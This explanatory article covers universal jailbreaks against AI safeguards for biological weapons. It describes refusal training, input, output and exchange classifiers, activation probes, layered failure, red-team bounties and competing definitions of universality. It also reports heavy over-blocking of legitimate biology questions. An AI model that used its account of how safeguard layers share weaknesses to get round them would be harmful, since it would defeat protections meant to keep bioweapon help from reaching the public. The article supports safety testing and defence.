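# Universal jailbreaks against biological misuse safeguards: what they are and how red teams search for them

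## Why AI developers block help with biological weapons, and what a jailbreak is

A universal jailbreak is a single reusable way of prompting an AI model that gets it to answer most of the harmful requests its developer meant to block in some domain. The domain here is biological weapons, which are pathogens or toxins that someone releases on purpose to cause disease or death. Since 2025, leading AI companies have added several layers of safeguards to their most capable models to block help with such weapons. They also invite outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and often pay them, hoping to learn about weaknesses before hostile users find them.

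### How a language model learns biology, and learns to refuse

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which engineers do not set by hand. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field commissioned by governments, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished model can answer questions about microbiology as well as poetry because its training data included both.

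Some developers try to filter dangerous material out of their training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this approach promising, but filters make errors on collections this large, and whether a passage is harmful depends on context. The virology papers that might make a model useful to a weapon-maker also make it useful to a virologist. So developers mostly let the model learn the science and then try to control what it outputs.

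Refusal training is the oldest of these controls. After the first stage of training, people write example answers and rate the model's own answers, and further training shifts the model's weights towards the answers they preferred. If the preferred reply to a request for weapons help is a polite refusal, the model becomes likely to decline similar requests. Developers also construct inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on those inputs.

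This produces a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule in the program, and the tendency is less dependable on inputs unlike anything in training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives some indication of how strong it was in mid-2025. Experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden biological help. With no other protection in place, the model OpenAI was about to release answered about 88 per cent of them safely, compared with 78 per cent for an earlier model, o4-mini. The test was hard by design, and a casual user would have met refusals more often. Still, a failure rate of about 12 per cent is high when the person asking can try again.

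A classifier is a separate model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and decides whether to block. An attacker then has to get past both the main model's refusals and the classifier, and the developer can retrain the classifier against a new attack without changing the main model. The drawback is over-blocking, which means stopping legitimate requests by mistake. OpenAI tuned its classifiers to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that they would sometimes interrupt safe ones. The safeguard stack is all the layers between a user and a harmful answer, including refusal training.

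### The intended adversary

Companies describe fairly precisely the people they worry a model could help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its threshold at a model that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar threshold. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets the "High" threshold at a model that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats.

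Developers reason that few people have the expertise to make biological weapons. Specialists whom Anthropic consulted said that making them takes considerable knowledge and skill and is prone to failure. A patient, well-informed assistant might supply part of what someone with a general science degree lacks, while a trained weapons scientist would already have much of what it could offer. Experts disagree about how much a model would help. Bengio and colleagues note that some regard equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures as serious barriers that remain even with a model's help.

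Novices are the first concern, but OpenAI's threat model has a second pathway, in which a model helps experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. OpenAI says it put protections in place against that as well. A group between novices and experts may deserve more attention than the formal thresholds give it. OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that had no refusal training. They thought the system would most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who have some laboratory experience and the judgement to spot a bad answer. They said a beginner would still lack practical skill, although a resourceful, persistent beginner worried them. These are the impressions of only seven people, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI mainly helps those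 with existing expertise or those without it.

Anthropic says that its newer safeguards against biological weapons are meant to block extended help through a whole project. They are not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known poison, though they may do so incidentally.

### Why biology is hard to police

Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves medicine and public health as well as harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the main weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological threat. A civil servant or a student might need the answer for work, and an attacker could use it too. All of them can send exactly the same request, and a model or classifier has little else to base a decision on.

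OpenAI deals with this by sorting biological content into three classes. The first is help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse all of it. The second, which it calls high-risk dual use, is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing a biological agent, whether for a vaccine or for an attack. The third is general explanation that would not equip anyone to run an experiment. When members of the public ask about a dual-use topic, the models are supposed to give only general explanations, without practical steps.

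The difficult cases are in the middle class, where a rule strict enough to hinder a would-be attacker also hinders vaccine researchers. Both companies have responded by checking who the user is. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some classifier blocks and monitors how they use the exemptions. In 2025 OpenAI planned a similar programme to give approved life-science customers detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking requests for weapons help. In May 2026 it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which supports trusted developers building tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

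Everyone else gets the cautious version, where the safeguards alone have to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, says that without robust safeguards these abilities are available to everyone, including people with harmful intentions.

### Jailbreaks and red teams

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards are meant to block. The term comes from phones and may mislead, because the attacker has no special access to the company's computers and types into the same box as every other user. The attacker is the user, which distinguishes a jailbreak from a prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document to make a model act against its user's wishes.

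Many jailbreaks may work for one question but fail on the next, so the attacker has to start again. A universal jailbreak is an approach that the attacker can reuse from one request to another.

Universal jailbreaks became widely known in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues reported that one piece of text could defeat language models' refusals across many different requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pointed out that attacks of this general kind had been described more than ten years earlier, and that its researchers still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use.

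Nobody can prove such a model safe by inspecting its weights, so developers test it by attacking it. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Here, red teams try to get answers that the safeguards should block, and they report what worked so that the developer can fix the safeguards. OpenAI asks its expert teams to attack all the defences together, as a determined and well-funded adversary would.

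According to OpenAI, most people who are good at breaking models cannot tell whether a biological answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, and most biologists have no experience breaking models. OpenAI uses both kinds of tester and pairs them for the most sophisticated attacks. A tester who cannot judge the answers may produce misleading results, either by reporting a success that would have been useless to a real attacker or by overlooking an answer that would have been useful.

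### From one layer to several

Until the spring of 2025, Anthropic released all its models under baseline protections, with refusal training as the main defence against requests for weapons help. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, a design it calls Constitutional Classifiers. At first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations and a reward scheme for outsiders who report universal jailbreaks.

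Anthropic made the decision as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers told the company that its performance was qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, assessed at the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic said it might withdraw the extra layers of protection if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

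OpenAI reached much the same position on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. But it reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and each new one was a little better, so small improvements could add up to crossing it even if no single one looked decisive. The safeguards included refusal training, automated monitoring of all the agent's traffic, and a process for finding and banning users who seek help with a biological threat.

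In June, OpenAI had said that early versions of the same layered plan were already running on models such as o3, which it placed below the threshold. In July, the layers went from a precaution it was testing to a condition of release. OpenAI then applied the same reasoning, in almost the same words, to the version of GPT-5 that works through a problem before answering. Google DeepMind took a comparable step in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the company added protections when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

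The developers made all these decisions because they could not rule out danger. Stronger evidence would have been hard to get, since a realistic test of whether a model helps people build a biological weapon might break the law, so researchers work with harmless substitutes. A sceptic can fairly object that the safeguards certainly hinder legitimate biologists, while their benefit is conjectural. The best answer is probably that an attack can't be undone, whereas a company can remove a classifier later, as Anthropic proposed to do if the evidence allowed it.

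### Hosted and open-weight models

Almost everything above assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which users reach through a website, an app or a programming interface. Because every request and answer passes through the developer's system, the developer can run a classifier, close an account, or fix a weakness once for all users.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. This has considerable benefits, since researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data elsewhere. But the developer can't force other people to run a classifier with their copies, or recall copies already in circulation. A person with moderate skill can also undo the refusal training by training the model a little further, so someone who has such a model hardly needs a jailbreak. Theft of a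 hosted model's weights would have a similar effect, which is why Anthropic tightened security for the weights of Claude Opus 4 when it introduced the new classifiers.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one protection that remains when a model's weights are copied. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

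What safeguards on hosted models can achieve therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. The UK AI Security Institute, relying on outside data, put the gap at four to eight months in its review of models released up to October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. If those figures held for biology, even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model would keep a given level of help out of general reach for only some months. They may not hold, because both describe general ability. An open-weight model that equals a hosted one at programming could be well behind it in virology, especially if its developer filtered the training data.

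## How the layers of a safeguard work and how they can fail together

A biology question sent to a hosted model passes through several checks before the user receives the full answer. Each check uses different information, and developers combine them hoping that an attack that gets past one will be stopped by another. Anthropic compares this to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. A universal jailbreak is, in effect, a method for getting past all the checks repeatedly.

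### One request, several checks

A graduate student might ask a chatbot why her cell cultures keep dying. Companies handle such questions differently, so the sequence described here combines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their systems.

An input classifier screens a user's message before the main model answers. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that detects only whether the text is about biology, and if it is, checks that take more compute follow. Screening at this point saves compute because it can stop a plainly dangerous request before the main model runs. But the classifier has only the wording of the request to go on, and the model's answer might be much more or much less dangerous than the request suggests.

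The main model then reads the conversation and may decline. Refusal training is the only layer that shapes the answer. It lets the model explain in general terms why cultures fail while leaving out practical steps, whereas a classifier can do little except allow or block text. But the attacker's text goes directly into the model that is supposed to refuse, and jailbreaks exploit this.

The main model produces intermediate numbers called activations as it reads and writes, and these are normally discarded. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find a model's internal state much harder to manipulate than its final wording. That seems plausible, although the better evidence for probes concerns which mistakes they make. Activations differ between models, so a developer needs a new probe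 for each model. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read activations, at least to its defences against cyberattacks.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate goes over a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Because this layer checks the answer, a cleverly worded question doesn't help an attacker if the answer is plainly a set of instructions for a weapon. But the system can't take back words that the user has already read.

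When a classifier flags a student's request, the system can stop responding or pass the request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The fallback detects nothing itself, but it makes a false alarm less disruptive because the student still gets some kind of answer. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets an answer too, so the arrangement depends on the second model being clearly weaker at biology.

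All of this happens within one conversation, but reviewers who look at accounts afterwards can examine months of use. NTI's *Risky Business*, an article from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's conclusion that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions. That gives reviewers time to notice a pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users developing conventional weapons, including rockets and drones, who spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole programme. Anthropic's investigators pieced it together from the accounts.

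The biological cases in the same investigation were less clear. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five, all involving researchers whose advanced work might also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic banned their accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, but that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Even a long record may therefore not be enough to distinguish an attacker from a scientist who is secretive about their work.

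Account review also comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it needs stored conversations, which some business customers don't want a supplier to keep. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. The system is due to reach customers in stages from autumn 2026.

### Training a classifier from written rules

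A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a company can't easily collect thousands of real conversations about making weapons. For the Constitutional Classifiers it described in 2025, Anthropic wrote rules and used language models to generate the examples.

The rules make up a document called a constitution, which lists in ordinary English what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked. The allowed list is needed because a classifier trained without one tends to flag anything related to the topic.

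Anthropic gives the constitution to a model that has not been trained to refuse. This model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and rewords these examples and puts them into the form of known jailbreaks, so that the training data contains the same content in many forms. A language model also invents new attacks. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless exchanges collected from contractors, not from its users. It then trains one language model on this data to judge requests and another to judge answers.

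The answer classifier is harder to train because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Each training example has a single label for the complete answer, but training penalises the classifier at every token where its estimate is far from that label. Anthropic got better results by scoring the highest estimate so far instead of the current one. This matches how the system runs, because harmless words later in the answer can't undo a decision to stop it.

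The main advantage of the method is that developers can respond quickly when the threat changes, by editing the constitution and generating new data. But every classifier trained on that data inherits the gaps in the rules and the synthetic examples.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. Without them, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

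These are good results, with two qualifications. The classifiers in this test guarded against chemical weapons, so the figures apply to biology only by analogy. They were also a later set than the one people had attacked for more than 3,000 hours, so the low refusal rate and the long human test belong to different systems. Anthropic had built the earlier set for strength, and it refused far more ordinary requests.

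### A cheaper first look

For a widely used model, 23.7 per cent more computing is expensive, and the increase applies to every conversation, although very few have anything to do with weapons. Anthropic published a redesign in 2026 that addressed both the cost and a weakness in the original.

The weakness came from judging requests and answers separately. Some requests and answers look harmless on their own but are harmful when read together. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request that produced it. In human testing, this more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. It also cost 50 per cent more to run than the pair it replaced.

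To reduce the compute required, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage never refuses anyone, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users, and a small model is good enough. In this version, about a tenth of traffic reached the second stage.

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. In the company's example with Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

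The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability: p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

When the probe is being trained, a dangerous answer and a safe one may begin with the same harmless paragraph. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that shared opening about a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. So Anthropic gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

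In the finished system the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the probe's score and the larger classifier's score count about equally. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal, or one in 2,000. Anthropic compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
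|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computing that Anthropic reports is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four designs. Relative to separate classifiers, the reduction is nearer 29-fold, which is still large. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1 per cent to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in its 2025 paper, but the version of the older design that it tested against the new system refused only 0.073 per cent. Much of the improvement in refusals seems to have come from retraining and resetting thresholds, and less from the new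 structure.

### When one attack fools every layer

Suppose, for illustration, that a stack has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, then of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 get past the second and one gets past the third, so the stack misses 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If instead the same 100 attacks get past all three layers, each layer still misses 10 per cent, but so does the stack, because the second and third layers stop nothing that the first missed.

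A universal jailbreak belongs to the second case, since it gets past every layer in its way.

Real stacks presumably fall somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness can let many more attacks through. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks, including a shared 2 per cent that fool all three, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. About 20 attacks in 1,000 get through, compared with one if all the failures were independent. Nearly all of them come from the shared 2 per cent, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. The developer would do better to look for what the layers have in common.

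The layers of a safeguard may have a lot in common. Two classifiers trained on the same invented examples are likely to have similar blind spots, especially if the developer built both from related language models. All the layers also run on the same infrastructure. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic concluded that testers should attack the infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

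Some of this overlap can be measured. Anthropic compared how different classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain forbidden help. Two ordinary classifiers of different sizes agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with either kind of outside classifier it was compared with. Combining the probe with one ordinary classifier stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers, and used less compute.

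That is fairly good evidence that reading a different kind of information makes errors more independent, but it doesn't show that they are fully independent. The probe was trained on the same pool of examples, with labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers. The company also chose the mix of scores that worked best on the test data, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance, though an equal mix did nearly as well. The exchanges were recordings, so nobody was adjusting an attack to fool the probe and the classifier at once. People later tried to do that against the complete system for an estimated 1,700 hours.

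Outsiders have a harder time, because a final refusal doesn't show which layer produced it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) expresses the combined result as a formula. Let P be 1 if the AI company's own safeguards block a request and 0 if they don't, and let D be the same for a layer added later. The final outcome is P + (1 − P)D, where 1 means blocked, because the added layer matters only for requests that got past the company's safeguards. Mahato attached several experimental filters to commercial models and tested six combinations on matched pairs of biology questions, one benign and one more sensitive. Two combinations passed his test for telling the two questions in a pair apart, and both used Claude Opus.

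Claude Opus was already blocking the sensitive questions 55 percentage points more often than the benign ones without the filters. One filter did not change that gap, and the other narrowed it by about four points. The filters would still have looked effective to anyone who measured only the final outcomes, which shows how one layer can be credited with blocking that another layer did. These were simple research filters, not commercial defences, so the result is little evidence of how good a company's classifiers are.

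### GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off

The most direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to turn the others off. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risk, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One had the full protection that the public would get. Another had its outer biological classifiers switched off, which left the model's own refusals as the main defence.

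One test measures whether an AI agent will help evade the safety screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. Every version refused every request with full protection. With the classifiers off, the early version refused 2.1 per cent of requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.

On this task, the early version depended almost entirely on its classifiers, so an attack that got past them would have met very little resistance from the model itself. A member of the public would not have noticed this weakness, because the early version would have refused every time, just as a model with two working layers would. SecureBio points out that a company may also deliberately switch off this outer layer for trusted customers, which removes it without a jailbreak.

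SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access, and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the corrected model refused every request. The public release followed on 17 November.

The finding concerns one benchmark, and the early version sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before continuing. SecureBio accepted that this reduced the direct risk but thought the advice might still transfer to harmful uses. Even so, a drop from 100 per cent to 2.1 per cent between one model and the next is large. A test of the whole stack would have missed it, and finding it took an outside group with unusual access.

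### The price of strictness

Adding layers can also block more legitimate requests. Suppose each of three layers wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them. If the layers' errors are independent, the stack blocks almost 3 per cent, because a request has to pass all three. If the layers all wrongly block the same requests, the stack blocks only 1 per cent. Independence therefore makes a stack harder to attack but also more frustrating to use. Anthropic's two-stage design avoids part of this problem, because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check.

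Average refusal rates hide how unevenly refusals are spread among users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. If the average were one refusal in 2,000 requests, and biology made up 1 per cent of traffic (an invented figure) but received all the refusals, 5 per cent of biology requests would be refused. Anthropic also found that its probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did.

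Refusal rates on biology questions alone can be much higher. Mahato tested four commercial models on a published set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Nothing a customer adds afterwards can reduce a model's refusal rate, because a further filter can't recover an answer that the company has withheld. The zero rates show that refusing a third of legitimate questions is a choice rather than a technical necessity, although refusing none doesn't make a model safer.

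Anthropic went much further with Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions at launch. Its tests had found that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help that the person could not get elsewhere. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including people with no interest in biology. So it accepted many false alarms and sent the blocked questions to a weaker model.

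Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke among users and that some people's sessions stopped halfway through a harmless task. Refusals also interfered with independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, went to a weaker model, so its published score for Fable 5 partly measures that model.

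In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. At launch the classifier had flagged many questions that were almost certainly harmless, as a wide safety margin. The new classifier was better at telling such questions from risky ones, so Anthropic could narrow the margin.

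The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors, who ask about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The student with the dying cell cultures would probably have got the weaker model both before and after the change.

Anthropic defends this by pointing to the dual-use problem. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A more accurate classifier helps with questions that merely sound dangerous, but it can't do much about work that is the same whoever does it. OpenAI likewise concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

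### Access for vetted biologists

Companies have therefore started to base biologists' access on who they are as well as what they ask. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which sends life sciences research questions to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 answers more of these questions, and biologists get access to it through a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic developed with the US government. When Anthropic announced the two models, it had enrolled the program's first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

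OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that the ordinary model would refuse, but still to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It runs without automated monitors that block answers in real time. The main safeguard is restricting who can use it. Applicants must show a legitimate scientific purpose, responsible oversight of their research and good security, and OpenAI verifies the identity of businesses. It then watches for misuse and can withdraw access.

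The programme began as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6.

Vetted customers have fewer safeguard layers that a universal jailbreak must beat, so the model's own refusals matter more for them than for the public. Vetting also adds a check that no prompt can bypass, because it happens before the applicant can use the model. This check can fail in other ways, such as through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to staff who need the model, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove people's access when they no longer need it.

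## What makes a jailbreak universal

For its 2025 classifier tests, Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Someone with such a jailbreak is in effect using a version of the model with no safeguards. A jailbreak can meet some of the definition's conditions and fail others.

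### Breadth, detail, reuse and the whole stack

The most obvious condition is breadth. A jailbreak that gets only one forbidden answer isn't universal, however alarming the answer, and one that works for biology may not work for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that protection can vary even within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Testers should therefore count only requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

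The answers also have to be about as detailed as those the model would give without safeguards. Answers that stay on the subject but contain only textbook generalities reveal little. OpenAI trains its models to answer dual-use questions from the public with such generalities, so a series of general answers may mean that refusal training is working. Accuracy matters too, because a specific and confident answer can still be wrong. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax.

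A universal jailbreak can be reused across many questions. An expert who can get any question answered but has to invent a new approach each time doesn't have one, because other people can't copy that skill from a web page. Automation makes this distinction less clear. Anthropic's definition covers a "potentially automated" approach, so a program that wrote a new prompt for every question might count as one universal jailbreak, while a person doing the same by hand would not. That seems reasonable, since other people can run the program.

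Finally, the attack has to get past all of the safeguards, which in practice means the layers that act during a conversation. A developer could learn something about its refusal training from a prompt that worked only with the outer classifiers off, as they were in some of SecureBio's tests, but the prompt would be useless to a member of the public. None of the definitions compared below requires an attack to avoid detection in a later review of the user's account, so a jailbreak can count as universal even if that review gets the user banned.

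### Narrow and transferable jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works only on a few requests or in particular circumstances. Jailbreaks fall on a continuum from narrow to universal. Anthropic has pointed out that some unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. The label can still have large consequences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak, in that case for cybersecurity, was no reason to recall a model.

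Universality is different from transfer, which is success against more than one model. The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that made universal jailbreaks widely known had both "universal" and "transferable" in its title, but a jailbreak can have either property without the other. A prompt that gets six companies' models to answer the same single question transfers well but is narrow. If another prompt gets one of those models to answer nearly every question but fails on the other five, it is universal for that model and doesn't transfer. Having both properties would make a jailbreak worse than having just one, because one company's fix would leave the other models exposed.

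Testers therefore need to say which model they mean. The UK AI Security Institute defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, scores each combination of model and domain separately, so an attack can be universal for chemistry requests to a model but fail on biology requests to the same model. The study found that some jailbreak components helped across models and domains, while the effect of others varied considerably.

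### Where four organisations draw the line

Under OpenAI's rule, which is the easiest to state, a universal jailbreak is a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a set. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a reward for a prompt that did this for ten biological and chemical safety questions, and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge that September. The GPT-5 rules required the prompt to work from a clean chat, with no earlier conversation, and without triggering moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that wording but reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a standing private programme, and *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) refers only to a "predefined biosafety challenge", without giving a number of questions.

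The other organisations count differently:

| Source of the definition | Requests answered | Quality of the answers | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 test | All 10 | At least half as detailed as an unguarded model's; results also reported for similar detail | Classifiers running |
| Anthropic, 2026 tests | All 8 | The same two levels of detail | Classifiers running |
| UK AI Security Institute | "A range", with no number | Accuracy close to that of a similarly capable unguarded model | One given model |
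| Timm and colleagues | At least 54 of 72 (75%) | Three automated graders must all pass the answer | Attack fixed in advance; one model and one domain at a time |
| OpenAI, bounties | All 10 in 2025, all 5 in April 2026 | No published standard | One prompt, clean chat, no moderation triggered |

Anthropic's tests are stricter than its own definition, which requires success on the vast majority of requests. Its 2026 paper loosened the definition further, to success on "a majority" of the target questions, though Anthropic still looked for attacks that worked on all of them. The paper also introduced a lower category, the high-risk vulnerability, for any attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Six out of eight is 75 per cent, the share that Timm and colleagues require for a universal jailbreak, so the same breadth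 of success can count as a universal jailbreak in one publication and as something less in another.

The required level of detail varies even within Anthropic's 2026 paper. When Anthropic compares its older classifiers with the exchange classifier, it counts an attack as universal if it answers all eight questions at half the detail. The main result for the finished system is that no attack answered all eight with detail comparable to an undefended model. This does not rule out attacks that answered all eight in less depth.

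A jailbreak's chance of passing a test falls quickly as the number of questions grows. If it works on a share *p* of requests in a domain, and each question is an independent draw from that domain, its chance of working on all *n* questions is *pⁿ*. A jailbreak that works on 90 per cent of requests has about a 35 per cent chance of passing with ten questions and 59 per cent with five. One that works on 70 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance with ten questions and 17 per cent with five. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five therefore made its challenge easier to pass by luck, unless the remaining questions were harder.

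When a rule requires success on a share of a large set, luck has less effect on whether a highly successful jailbreak passes. Under the 54-of-72 rule, the 90 per cent jailbreak would pass almost every time. The 70 per cent jailbreak would pass about one time in five, because its success rate is close to the 75 per cent threshold.

Real questions aren't equally hard, though. In Anthropic's 2025 test, attackers submitted more than 30 reports that answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four that answered the hardest. If an attack must answer all ten questions to count as universal, one unusually well-guarded question can disqualify it, even if the other nine would have been more useful to a real attacker. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

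A tester who can see the questions can also shape a prompt around them, so the prompt may look reusable but fail on new questions. Timm and colleagues reduce this risk by screening attacks on smaller sets first, so at least 40 of the 72 requests in the final test played no part in the screening. A bounty with five or ten fixed questions has less protection unless the organiser tries the winning prompt on other questions.

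### Four invented attempts

Suppose four people attack the same model with ten target questions that fairly represent the domain. The first gets full answers to nine. The second gets vague answers to all ten. The third gets one full answer and nothing else. The fourth gets full answers to all ten but has to devise a new approach for each. The proportions in the table also apply to tests with a different number of questions.

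| Definition | Nine answered fully | Ten answered vaguely | One answered fully | Ten answered fully, with new work on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, written definition | Universal | No | No | No, unless a program does the work |
| Anthropic, rule used in tests | No, but high-risk | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Universal | No | No | No |
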